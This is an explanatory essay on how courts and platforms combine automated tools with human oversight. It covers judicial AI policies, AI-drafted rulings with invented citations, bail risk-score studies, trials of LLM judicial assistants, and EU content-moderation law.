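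The 2025 guidance advises judges against using AI for legal analysis, or for legal research they can't verify independently. Yet Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the Ministry of Justice plans to test AI that analyses case material and does legal research for Crown Court judges, who try serious crimes. The plan can be consistent with the guidance if the new tools search reliable databases, since the guidance was mainly about public chatbots. But a judge with a backlog will probably check less as the tools improve, and verifying every output will take more work than it seems to.

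The American guidance is the least firm. The judiciary has never published it, according to InternetUA, and describes it as temporary. A 24-member task force has since identified more than 60 issues to consider and may present further work within a year. In the meantime, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). Some local courts are stricter. Under a policy quoted in D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*, court staff and judges in the District of Columbia "may not delegate decision-making responsibilities to any AI tool".

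China's opinions put the most emphasis on the judge's role. AI output may serve only as a reference, and judges may decline the help or stop using it at any time. But the same document promotes software that warns when a ruling departs from those in similar cases, and lists it among the tools for managing courts. Judges can still rule as they think right after a warning. If their superiors see it too, however, the departure may count against them, and a judge could end up following the software even though no one delegated the decision to it.

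Brazil has gone furthest in sorting tools by risk. It treats software that draws conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts as high-risk. Unlike the EU, it treats text that helps a judge prepare a ruling as low-risk, provided the judge supervises it and settles the final version. But the court's system must record when a judge uses generative AI to help write a ruling, so auditors can look for patterns even if the ruling does not mention AI.

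In the Colombian case, a judge in Cartagena asked ChatGPT questions while ruling on an autistic child's medical costs, and quoted the answers in the judgment. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process because the judge had already reached and justified the decision before consulting the chatbot. It still ordered the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines, which the council did in December 2024. The court's test is sensible in principle, but usually only the judge knows whether the decision came before the chatbot's answers.

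### Two rulings that American judges withdrew

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the company's lawyer wrote to point out that the opinion misstated case outcomes and contained invented quotations, the ABA Journal reported. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and issued a corrected version in late August that reached the same result.

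Neals (2025) later explained in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Neals's rules banned this, but the judge had told staff about them only in person. The opinion was an early draft that should have gone through several rounds of review, and someone had put it on the public record by mistake.

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary order blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). It also misquoted the law and referred to four people who do not appear in the case. Wingate replaced the order within three days but blamed "clerical errors" and refused to say more, according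 to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

The explanation came only in October, after Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges. Wingate (2025) disclosed that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant", and attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight". Here too, an early draft had gone onto the record without the usual review.

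Both judges then added checks. Neals put the ban on generative AI in research and drafting into writing and strengthened the review of opinions. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, and staff print each cited case and attach it to the final version. Printing the cases helps catch invented citations because staff will find no case to print. It would not have caught the 11 extra plaintiffs, though the second clerk might have. These checks take place before the draft reaches the judge, so they do not replace the judge's own reading.

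Both courts already had a review procedure, and in both cases the losing side's lawyers found the errors by reading the ruling closely. Someone without a lawyer would have been much less likely to notice them.

The Mississippi case went to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the AI errors should not matter because Wingate had decided the outcome before the clerk produced the draft, the Star Herald reported. This resembles the reasoning in Colombia, but on 22 October 2026 the appeals court overturned a later, longer-lasting injunction by Wingate and gave the case to another judge. It found that "an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings" (quoted in Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage*, 2026). The judges also thought that Wingate had misapplied the law, so the AI errors were not the only reason for their decision.

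A reassignment is the strongest response so far in a federal case of this kind, but state courts have also begun to act. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking the citations. In Oklahoma, according to Dechert, investigators questioned a judge who admitted using ChatGPT for research and issuing an order that cited two nonexistent cases.

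### Estonia's "robot judge"

Neals and Wingate both had a duty to decide and failed to check. A different proposal is to let the machine decide first. Many accounts begin with Estonia. According to a *Wired* article of March 2019, its justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for disputes under €7,000. Parties would upload their documents, the software would decide, and a human judge would hear any appeal.

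A story that Estonia was developing an AI judge spread widely, but the country's Ministry of Justice denied it in 2022. The ministry said that it was not working to replace human judges with AI, for small claims or in general, and that the public sector had never had such a project or ambition. It was looking for ways to automate procedural steps in the courts. Estonia therefore provides no evidence about how well automated judgments work.

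### A machine first and a judge afterwards

The best argument for letting software decide small claims is how little time judges can give them now. Saxena reports that panellists at a Stanford conference in April 2026 described American judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings, and three-quarters of litigants without a lawyer. In a three-hour morning, 100 cases leave less than two minutes each. The fair comparison is between software and that hearing, rather than a judge who has a day to think. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, argued in May 2026 that AI would make justice quicker and cheaper (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, 2026). He also thinks the public will probably come to accept decisions made by AI.

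A 2006 EU regulation provides a partial precedent. It lets courts use an automated procedure to examine applications for a European order for payment, which covers uncontested cross-border debts. The defendant then has 30 days to object and need not give reasons. An objection ends the simplified procedure, and the claim can continue before an ordinary court. Human rights law also leaves some room for delegation, because the Strasbourg court has accepted since the 1980s that a body that isn't a proper tribunal may decide first, provided that a court with full power over the facts and the law can then hear the case.

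Software could save judges a lot of time. Suppose a court hears 10,000 small claims a year for 30 minutes each, which takes 5,000 hours. If software decided them all and the losing party objected in 20% of cases, judges could hear each of those 2,000 cases for an hour, twice as long as before, in a total of 2,000 hours. These figures are assumptions, but hour-long hearings would still save time overall at any objection rate below 50%.

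Which errors get corrected depends on who objects. If the software got 5% of the cases wrong, 500 people a year would lose a case they should have won. If half of them objected and the judge corrected every error, 250 wrong decisions would remain, and nobody would know which they were. People who are ill, poor or afraid of courts are probably the least likely to object, and the sums matter most to them. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research foundation, found in 2020 that, in the places that had data, courts had resolved more than 70% of debt-collection lawsuits in the preceding decade by default judgment, which usually means that the defendant never responded.

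This evidence suggests that many people who needed a judge to review their case afterwards would not use their right to one. But it also shows that human courts already find for creditors in many cases without hearing the other side. For defendants who don't respond, software that checked whether the debt was documented and still legally enforceable might offer better protection than a clerk processing forms in bulk.

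Another objection is that a reviewing judge who sees the machine's decision before hearing the parties may give it too much weight. Experiments could test whether judges do this. To avoid the risk, the judge should start afresh, without the machine's decision in the file. Large creditors that file thousands of claims could also learn what wording the software favours, an advantage that a tenant defending a single claim would not have. Deputat worries that losing parties could abuse appeals by filing them merely because a machine was involved, and suggests safeguards that vary with the value and complexity of the claim.

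Existing rules would not easily allow the scheme. Software that drafts decisions in small claims is high-risk under the AI Act even when a judge approves every one. If the software's decision became final whenever nobody objected, the final decision could hardly be called "human-driven". The English position statement rules out the scheme because the software would determine outcomes, and the Chinese opinions also rule it out. The Council of Europe's guidelines guarantee access to a human judge, which the scheme provides, but they also state that output from generative AI is never binding. An unopposed decision by a language model would be binding in practice. A payment order from software that follows fixed rules would avoid this last problem and might not count as AI under the EU Act.

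The case for automation is strongest when a debt is for a known amount under a signed contract, because the software mostly checks documents and dates. It is much weaker when a tenant claims that the landlord promised a repair over the telephone, because somebody has to decide whom to believe, and that cannot be judged from a form. A workable scheme would identify such disputes before the software decided anything and send them straight to a judge.

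## What judges do with scores and AI drafts

Court rules leave the decision to the judge, but this protects people only if judges notice when the software is wrong. The best evidence on whether they do comes from American bail decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a risk score. Within a couple of years, researchers can see whether released defendants missed court or were arrested again.

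### Twelve questions and a cut-off

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reproduces the version the state used from March 2011 to July 2013, which had twelve questions and added points for certain answers.

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Charged with a new offence while another case is pending | 7 |
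| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past 12 months | 2 |
| Warrant for missing court, or an earlier failure to appear on a felony or misdemeanour charge | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanour convictions | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a serious felony (class A, B or C) | 1 |
| Earlier failure to appear on a criminal traffic charge | 1 |
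| Earlier felony convictions | 1 |
| Earlier convictions for violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk. The judge saw the risk level but not the total.

Suppose the police arrest a woman for shoplifting while she has another case pending, which gives her 7 points. She also has a misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2), and has lived in the area for only six months (2). With 13 points, she is a moderate risk. If officials also cannot verify that she has enough to live on, a fourteenth point makes her a high risk. She may get that point because she is poor, or only because her employer did not answer the telephone.

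A score predicts behaviour but does not determine how the judge should respond. In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature added a recommendation that judges not set money bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail, for anyone in the low or moderate risk band. The choice of cut-off was political, since statistics cannot determine how many missed court dates would justify keeping one person in jail.

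Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants using their age and eight facts about their charges and criminal record. It produces one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag for violence. Its designers derived the weights for these factors from a dataset of 750,000 observations. Each jurisdiction applies its own rules to turn the scores into a recommendation, so two people with identical scores can get different advice in different counties.

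### Outcomes that nobody sees

In 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for a man arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can know whether he would have come to court if the judge had let him go home.

Every comparison of judges with scores is missing some outcomes. Researchers can see what happens after a judge releases someone, but not what a detained person would have done if released. Testing the score only on released defendants can mislead, because judges may jail the people who seem most dangerous, perhaps because of something the score leaves out. The people they release would then be safer than others with the same score. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

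One remedy is to choose at random which hearings give the judge a score. In an invented example, a court holds 1,000 hearings without the score and 1,000 with it. Without it, judges release 750 people with no cash bail, and 150 of them reoffend. With it, they release 740, and 145 reoffend. Because the cases were divided at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released. Judges with the score released five fewer of these people, so they must have demanded bail from five more. But they also released 595 people who did not reoffend, instead of 600, so they demanded bail unnecessarily from five more. The total number of mistakes is the same in both groups, although nobody knows what that total is.

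Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used this reasoning to analyse a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. They also estimated how the score would do without a judge, which is harder because a judge made the decision at every hearing. Some people whom the score would have released had to post bail, so their behaviour without bail is unknown. The researchers therefore reported a range from the worst case to the best.

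### One score in two states

The Dane County trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first report on it by the Harvard statistician Kosuke Imai and colleagues, explains that a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. The number, which prosecutors could not manipulate, determined whether the judge saw the PSA and its recommendation.

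Associated Press (2019) described a bail hearing for a man accused of throwing a woman to the floor, punching her and taking her phone when she called 911. He had also missed a court date. The official deciding on bail said it was "a close call" and chose to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", so the man did not have to pay.

In the 1,891 cases that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, judges decided differently from the score-based recommendation about 30% of the time when they did not see it and about 25% of the time when they did. Seeing it did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, in which judges released people who then misbehaved or demanded cash bail from people who would not have misbehaved.

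The score alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often, especially for non-white defendants. Whether that makes the judges better depends on how bad one considers unnecessary bail compared with a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the data support preferring the judges if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad. For violent crime, they do so even if it is only 0.35 times as bad. The data were interim, and the researchers used them to illustrate their method.

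*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score moved judges' decisions modestly towards its recommendations, but that the final results were similar with and without the score. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not. Of all defendants whose judges saw scores, 28% committed a new offence, against 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

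Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. Actual rates of missed court dates rose only a little with the score, so the score may have given judges little information. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave without cash bail but behave with it. If so, even perfect predictions could hardly have reduced crime through bail decisions, though they could have spared some people unnecessary cash bail.

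In four Utah counties, by contrast, judges were often harsher than the same score recommended. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests there, again with random assignment of who saw the PSA. Utah judges make this decision from papers alone, without a hearing. When the PSA recommended release without bail, judges who did not see the recommendation demanded cash in about 80% of cases. Seeing it lowered that to about 72%, so judges still rejected most recommendations to release.

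Whether this made Utah's decisions better depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does. The more harm Imai and colleagues assumed it does, the more clearly their analysis favoured giving judges the score. They also argue that risk scores predict the wrong thing, because a score estimates whether someone will offend if released, while a judge needs to know whether bail would prevent the offence. Bail prevents no crime among people who would behave the same with or without it, and it may push others towards crime.

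Random assignment alone is not enough to estimate this. Imai and colleagues also had to assume they could see everything that influenced the judges, and they collected the files, including the arresting officers' sworn statements. The assumption is plausible when there is no hearing, but it would fail if a judge remembered the defendant from an earlier case.

### Why judges follow advice

Kentucky's 2011 law made it possible to separate the effect of advice from the effect of a prediction, because judges had already seen the risk bands before the law took effect. In the months before the law, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges decided against money bail in only 32% of them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared how decisions changed for these defendants and for high-risk defendants, to whom the new recommendation did not apply. The scoring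 formula stayed the same, so a difference between the two groups' changes should reflect the law.

Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of this rise came from the law also requiring judges to consider the risk band, which Albright estimates they had previously done in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% rise in lenient decisions for defendants near the cut-off to the recommendation alone.

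Albright's explanation is that a recommendation from the legislature lets judges share the blame when someone they release commits a crime. Everyone can see that mistake, unlike the mistake of jailing someone harmless. Something similar appears to happen before elections. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and there was little change in how many defendants misbehaved.

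Albright's main result concerns what judges decided, so unobserved outcomes do not distort it. For the same reason, it does not show whether the extra releases were right. Following advice is also not necessarily automation bias, because the advice may be good, or judges may knowingly follow bad advice to protect themselves.

Wrong advice is a better test of whether judges correct errors. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of American sentencing guidelines, where the people calculating the recommended sentence sometimes made mistakes. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low still affected the sentences, although the judges had full authority to ignore them. This is the nearest equivalent in court to the mammogram experiment.

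A number may influence a judge's sentence even when it has nothing to do with the case. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites an experiment in which the numbers rolled on rigged dice made sentences harsher or milder on identical facts. A risk score contains some information, so its influence is easier to defend, but it may influence the judge more than that information justifies.

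### When judges override the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes.

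The researchers used differences between judges to deal with unseen outcomes. Within a shift, chance largely determines which judge gets which defendant, and some judges release nearly everyone. The behaviour of their defendants comes close to showing what would happen if nobody stayed in jail. The researchers plotted each judge's rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) against the judge's release rate and drew a line through the points. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gave a misconduct rate of 14.7%.

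They repeated this for different risk cut-offs to compare each judge fairly with the algorithm. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, for example, they estimated how the 85% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order would do equally well in this comparison.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Nearly 70% of judges did no better with their overrides than chance. This largely supports Green's doubts about human oversight, but about 10% of judges did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

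The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and in similar cases, so the difference came from their use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also relied too heavily on out-of-state addresses. They became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They were also much more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

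These findings depend on the extended line. Without it, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The researchers got similar results when they drew the line in other ways and counted different kinds of misconduct. Their estimates are also too imprecise to identify reliably which individual judges are good, so the city could not simply let the best tenth override the score and require the rest to follow it.

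The result seems to contradict the one from Dane County, where the score did worse than the judges, partly because the two studies made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judges with the recommendations as they stood, including their harshness. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness and compared only how well judges and the algorithm picked whom to release. The tools also differed. The city had developed its algorithm on local defendants, and its scores predicted misconduct well, unlike the PSA in Dane County.

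Sentencing judges have more reasons to depart from a score, because they may consider punishment and blame as well as risk. A judge might be lenient to a 19-year-old for being immature, even though young defendants often have high scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), a study of sentencing in Virginia, found that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggested they had other aims. An earlier version found that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Stevenson and Doleac also report that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

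Virginia explicitly told judges that the tool was meant to reduce the prison population, but there was no net reduction, according to a summary of a talk by Stevenson published by Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021). *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, groups the Virginia study with work that typically compares outcomes before and after a tool is introduced. This approach largely avoids the problem of unseen outcomes because it measures the overall effect, not whether each decision was right. However, other changes in the same period can also affect the totals.

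Overrides can also be unequal. In a 2024 version of the Kentucky study, Albright found that the advice not to set money bail helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same score, which widened the racial gap. The main reason was that judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the advice.

Judges can defer too much and override too often. In the mid-Atlantic city, the share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention, although judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. The advice clearly influenced them, and their overrides were mostly poor decisions. The evidence for deference comes from studies in which the advice changed or was wrong. I find it more secure than the evidence for bad overrides, which comes from comparing outcomes and requires stronger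 assumptions, but it rarely shows that a defendant was worse off.

### Language models in the judge's place

A risk score estimates one thing about a defendant, while a language model can write the whole ruling. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the file differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court's ruling was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. The human judges were more easily swayed by "legally irrelevant" factors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

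The law school's note leaves open whether this reflects the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. Whether someone prefers the model may depend on whether they care more about treating like cases alike or about responding to the individual defendant. The study used a single simulated case, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

Another difficulty with sentencing experiments is that nobody knows the correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average of the judges' sentences as its benchmark and found that every model came closer to it than the judges did. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. If five judges choose 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years, the average is 4, and the judges differ from it by an average of 1.2 years. A model that always answers 4.5 years differs by only half a year. It is more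 consistent than the judges, but if all five judges are too harsh, the model is too harsh as well.

Bail decisions can be tested against real behaviour. When Ben-Michael and colleagues put a language model in the judge's place in the Dane County data, its decisions were less accurate than the judge's. Their paper dates from October 2024, so it too is weak evidence about current models.

### Judges with an AI assistant

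None of these experiments shows what happens when a judge works with a model's draft. The closest evidence comes from Pakistan, where Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) ran an experiment with 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total. They built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches 129,235 Pakistani judgments and statutes and links its answers to the passages it found.

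The judges were randomly assigned to three groups: 1,197 got the assistant and training in how to use it, 180 got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course. Courts with more judges from the group trained to use the assistant resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was about 1,848 cases a year per district, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges did not report working longer hours.

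The trial measured the quality of decisions less directly than their number. Litigants can appeal only if they notice a mistake and can afford to challenge it, so a low appeal rate does not rule out errors. The researchers also had a GPT model compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the trial, and it rated the later ones slightly better. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with its choices 70.6% of the time and with each other 73%. The model was therefore about as reliable as a lawyer at comparing texts, but a well-written judgment can still be based on a misread contract.

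### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

The training in Pakistan is the most substantial attempt so far to prevent uncritical use. Over three weeks, judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and repeatedly checked its answers against the sources. Chat records show that they used it about four times as much as judges who had taken only the general course. They made more requests to improve or summarise a text and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. The training therefore steered judges away from risky uses, but the trial did not measure whether they became better at spotting errors.

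Another option is to give judges advice only when it is likely to help. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County data to calculate when judges should see the PSA. They found that judges should see it only when both risk scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on, which excludes the vast majority of cases. Even then, the expected improvement was small. In the election study, judges under public pressure followed the algorithm more, without any clear benefit. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which extra facts matter, such as a defendant's ability to pay, but they did not test this.

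A more direct test would be to put deliberate errors into AI drafts and count how many the judges caught. A court could do this with closed cases, without risk to any litigant.

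## How platforms remove posts and where people check

A judge who receives a risk score still decides the case, but on a large platform software makes most removals without human review. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them automatically, Social Media Today reports. People influence these removals mostly beforehand, by writing the rules and labelling the examples the software learns from, or afterwards, when a user complains.

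### From upload to penalty

When someone uploads a picture or video, the platform's software usually compares it first with a database of material the company has already banned. The software turns the file into a short code, called a hash, that barely changes if someone crops or compresses the image. If the code is close enough to one in the database, the platform can block the upload at once. Platforms use this method against known images of child sexual abuse, terrorist videos and pirated films.

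Matching software applies an earlier decision to every copy of a post, even if that decision was wrong. In 2022 the Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews some decisions by Facebook's owner Meta, considered the case of a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. Meta had wrongly added the cartoon to its store of images to remove, and the software then removed other users' copies. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, but the cartoon stayed in the store until the Board took up the case.

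Matching can't find anything new, so platforms also use classifiers. Policy staff write the rules, and other workers label thousands of posts as permitted or forbidden under them. The classifier learns from these labels and gives each new post a score, such as 0.93 for hate speech. Staff also set the score thresholds for removal and review. For example, the platform might remove everything above 0.95, send posts between 0.70 and 0.95 to a reviewer and leave the rest up. Lowering the review threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 can send more additional posts to review than one reviewer sees in a career.

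A reviewer typically sees the post next to a list of policy headings and ticks the ones that apply. Clyde (2021) points out in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that by then software has chosen, without the reviewer's input, which posts are suspect and which of those a person sees.

Harder cases go to specialists, though very few posts get as much attention as a video that a Pakistani news outlet posted on Facebook in May 2023. It showed a politician calling in parliament for the hanging of public officials, including himself. Meta's systems flagged it 45 times. One reviewer found a violation and another did not, and policy experts then decided that the video could stay up. The Oversight Board agreed.

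The last step is a penalty on the account. Platforms usually count violations, and a user with several loses some features and eventually the account. YouTube, for instance, closes a channel after three strikes within 90 days. A wrong removal can therefore do more damage than the loss of one post.

### A million posts

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts and 1% of them break the rules. A classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

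| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts that break the rules | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Permitted posts | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| All posts | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

Only about a third of the flags are right (9,500 of 29,300). This share is the classifier's precision. Its recall, the share of forbidden posts that it catches, is 95%. Precision is low because permitted posts outnumber forbidden ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. Overall accuracy is misleading here because the classifier is right about 98% of all posts, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99%.

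If the platform removed every flagged post, it would take down two permitted posts for every forbidden one. At one minute per post, a person would need about 490 hours to review them all. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they judged 90% of the flagged posts correctly, they would still remove 1,980 permitted posts and leave up 950 forbidden ones, and they would never see the 500 forbidden posts that the classifier missed.

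Platforms save time by removing the highest-scoring posts without review. Suppose that a stricter threshold catches 60% of the forbidden posts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the permitted ones. The software then removes 6,990 posts on its own, and people check the other 22,310 flagged posts, which takes about 370 hours. About one in seven of the automatic removals (990 posts) is wrong. The platform could still truthfully report that its software wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts.

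These mistakes add up for a frequent user. If the platform closes an account after three removals in 90 days, someone who publishes ten permitted posts a day has about a 6% chance of losing the account through software errors alone. That figure assumes the errors are independent, but they probably cluster on people who write about subjects like war, sex or drugs. Most users would then face a much smaller risk, and a few would face a far larger one.

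### What EU law requires of the first decision

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) does not require a person to look at a post before a platform removes it. Article 14 requires platforms to describe their moderation tools in their terms, including algorithms and human review. Article 14(4) requires them to enforce those terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for users' fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression. The Act sets no maximum error rate, but a platform that knowingly removed two permitted posts for every forbidden one would struggle to show that it was enforcing its terms proportionately.

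Anyone can notify a platform of content they consider illegal. Article 16(6) requires the platform to decide on these notices in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner. A platform that uses automated means to process or decide on a notice must tell the person who sent it.

Under Article 17, a platform must give a clear and specific statement of reasons to anyone whose post it removes or makes less visible, or whose payments, service or account it suspends. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or contract term the platform relied on and why the content falls under it, and the ways to contest the decision. Where applicable, it must also disclose the use of automated means in taking the decision and whether software detected the content. The requirement does not apply to bulk commercial spam.

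The platform does not have to tell the user the classifier's score, the threshold or how long a reviewer looked at the post. A statement can meet the requirements even if a person approved the removal in four seconds. The Act requires human involvement only when the user complains. Article 22 of the GDPR may apply before then if the restriction is fully automated and serious enough, as in Danny Mekić's case against X.

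The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content, published on EUR-Lex, lets a national authority order a platform to take material down within one hour. The authority judges the material and must give its reasons, and the platform carries out the order. If an authority finds that a platform is exposed to terrorist content, for instance after two or more final removal orders in 12 months, the platform must choose and take measures against it. It does not have to use automated tools, as eucrim's *Regulation Addressing the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Passed* explains. If it does, it needs effective safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification".

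Human verification matters because the regulation exempts journalism, education, art and research, and requires an assessment of a post's true purpose. The same execution video can be propaganda on one account and evidence on another. But the regulation does not specify whether a person must verify every removal or only a sample.

Copyright law relies more openly on filters. Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive (unrelated to Article 17 of the Digital Services Act) makes large sharing platforms liable for users' uploads unless they do their best to keep out works that rightholders have identified. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the main part of this rule as a threat to free expression. The Court refused in April 2022 (case C-401/19). It saw no valid alternative to automatic recognition tools, according to The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge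 to Article 17* (2022).

The Court also limited what filters may block. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content. Platforms also can't be required to block uploads if they would have to make their own independent assessment to find them unlawful. Matching can show that a video contains 20 seconds of a film, but not whether the clip is a parody or a quotation, both of which the directive permits. The ruling leaves the human check to the complaint stage.

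### Why the figures are hard to compare

Online platforms, except small ones, must send their statements of reasons to a public database, with personal data removed. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms for a 180-day period in 2026, or about 21 million a day. The platforms labelled 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

That percentage is a poor guide to social media. According to Maynard, who has analysed the database, Google Shopping files the large majority of statements, almost entirely about product listings. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) counted 630 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms in the second half of 2025 and compared them with the companies' own transparency reports, which followed a common EU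 template for the first time.

The first two columns of figures below count, in millions, the restrictions that each platform imposed on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. In principle the two counts should match. The other two columns give the platforms' own estimates for their automated systems. The YouTube row leaves out advertisements.

| Platform | Database | Company report | Precision | Recall |
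| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.0 | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 168.6 | 184.3 | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 0.7 | 19.8 | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 | 98% | 94% |
| X | None | 20.9 | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube | 0.2 | 30.0 | 86% | 0.15% |

Part of the difficulty is what counts as an automated decision. If a moderator approves the removal of 500 near-identical posts with one click, for example, it isn't obvious which label is right. In the database, TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated and X almost none, although X often acted nearly instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decision in the database as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already pointed out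 this mismatch. Pinterest called 99% of its decisions partially automated in one of the two sources and reported very high levels of full automation in the other. Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define the categories more explicitly.

Platforms also count different things. In the second half of 2025, TikTok's EU total was 112 million removals, 169 million statements or 259 million restrictions, depending on the source. The removals figure included comments for the first time, according to Global Dating Insights. TikTok (2025) had reported 27.8 million removals for the previous six months, so the apparent fourfold rise is probably weak evidence of a change in users' behaviour.

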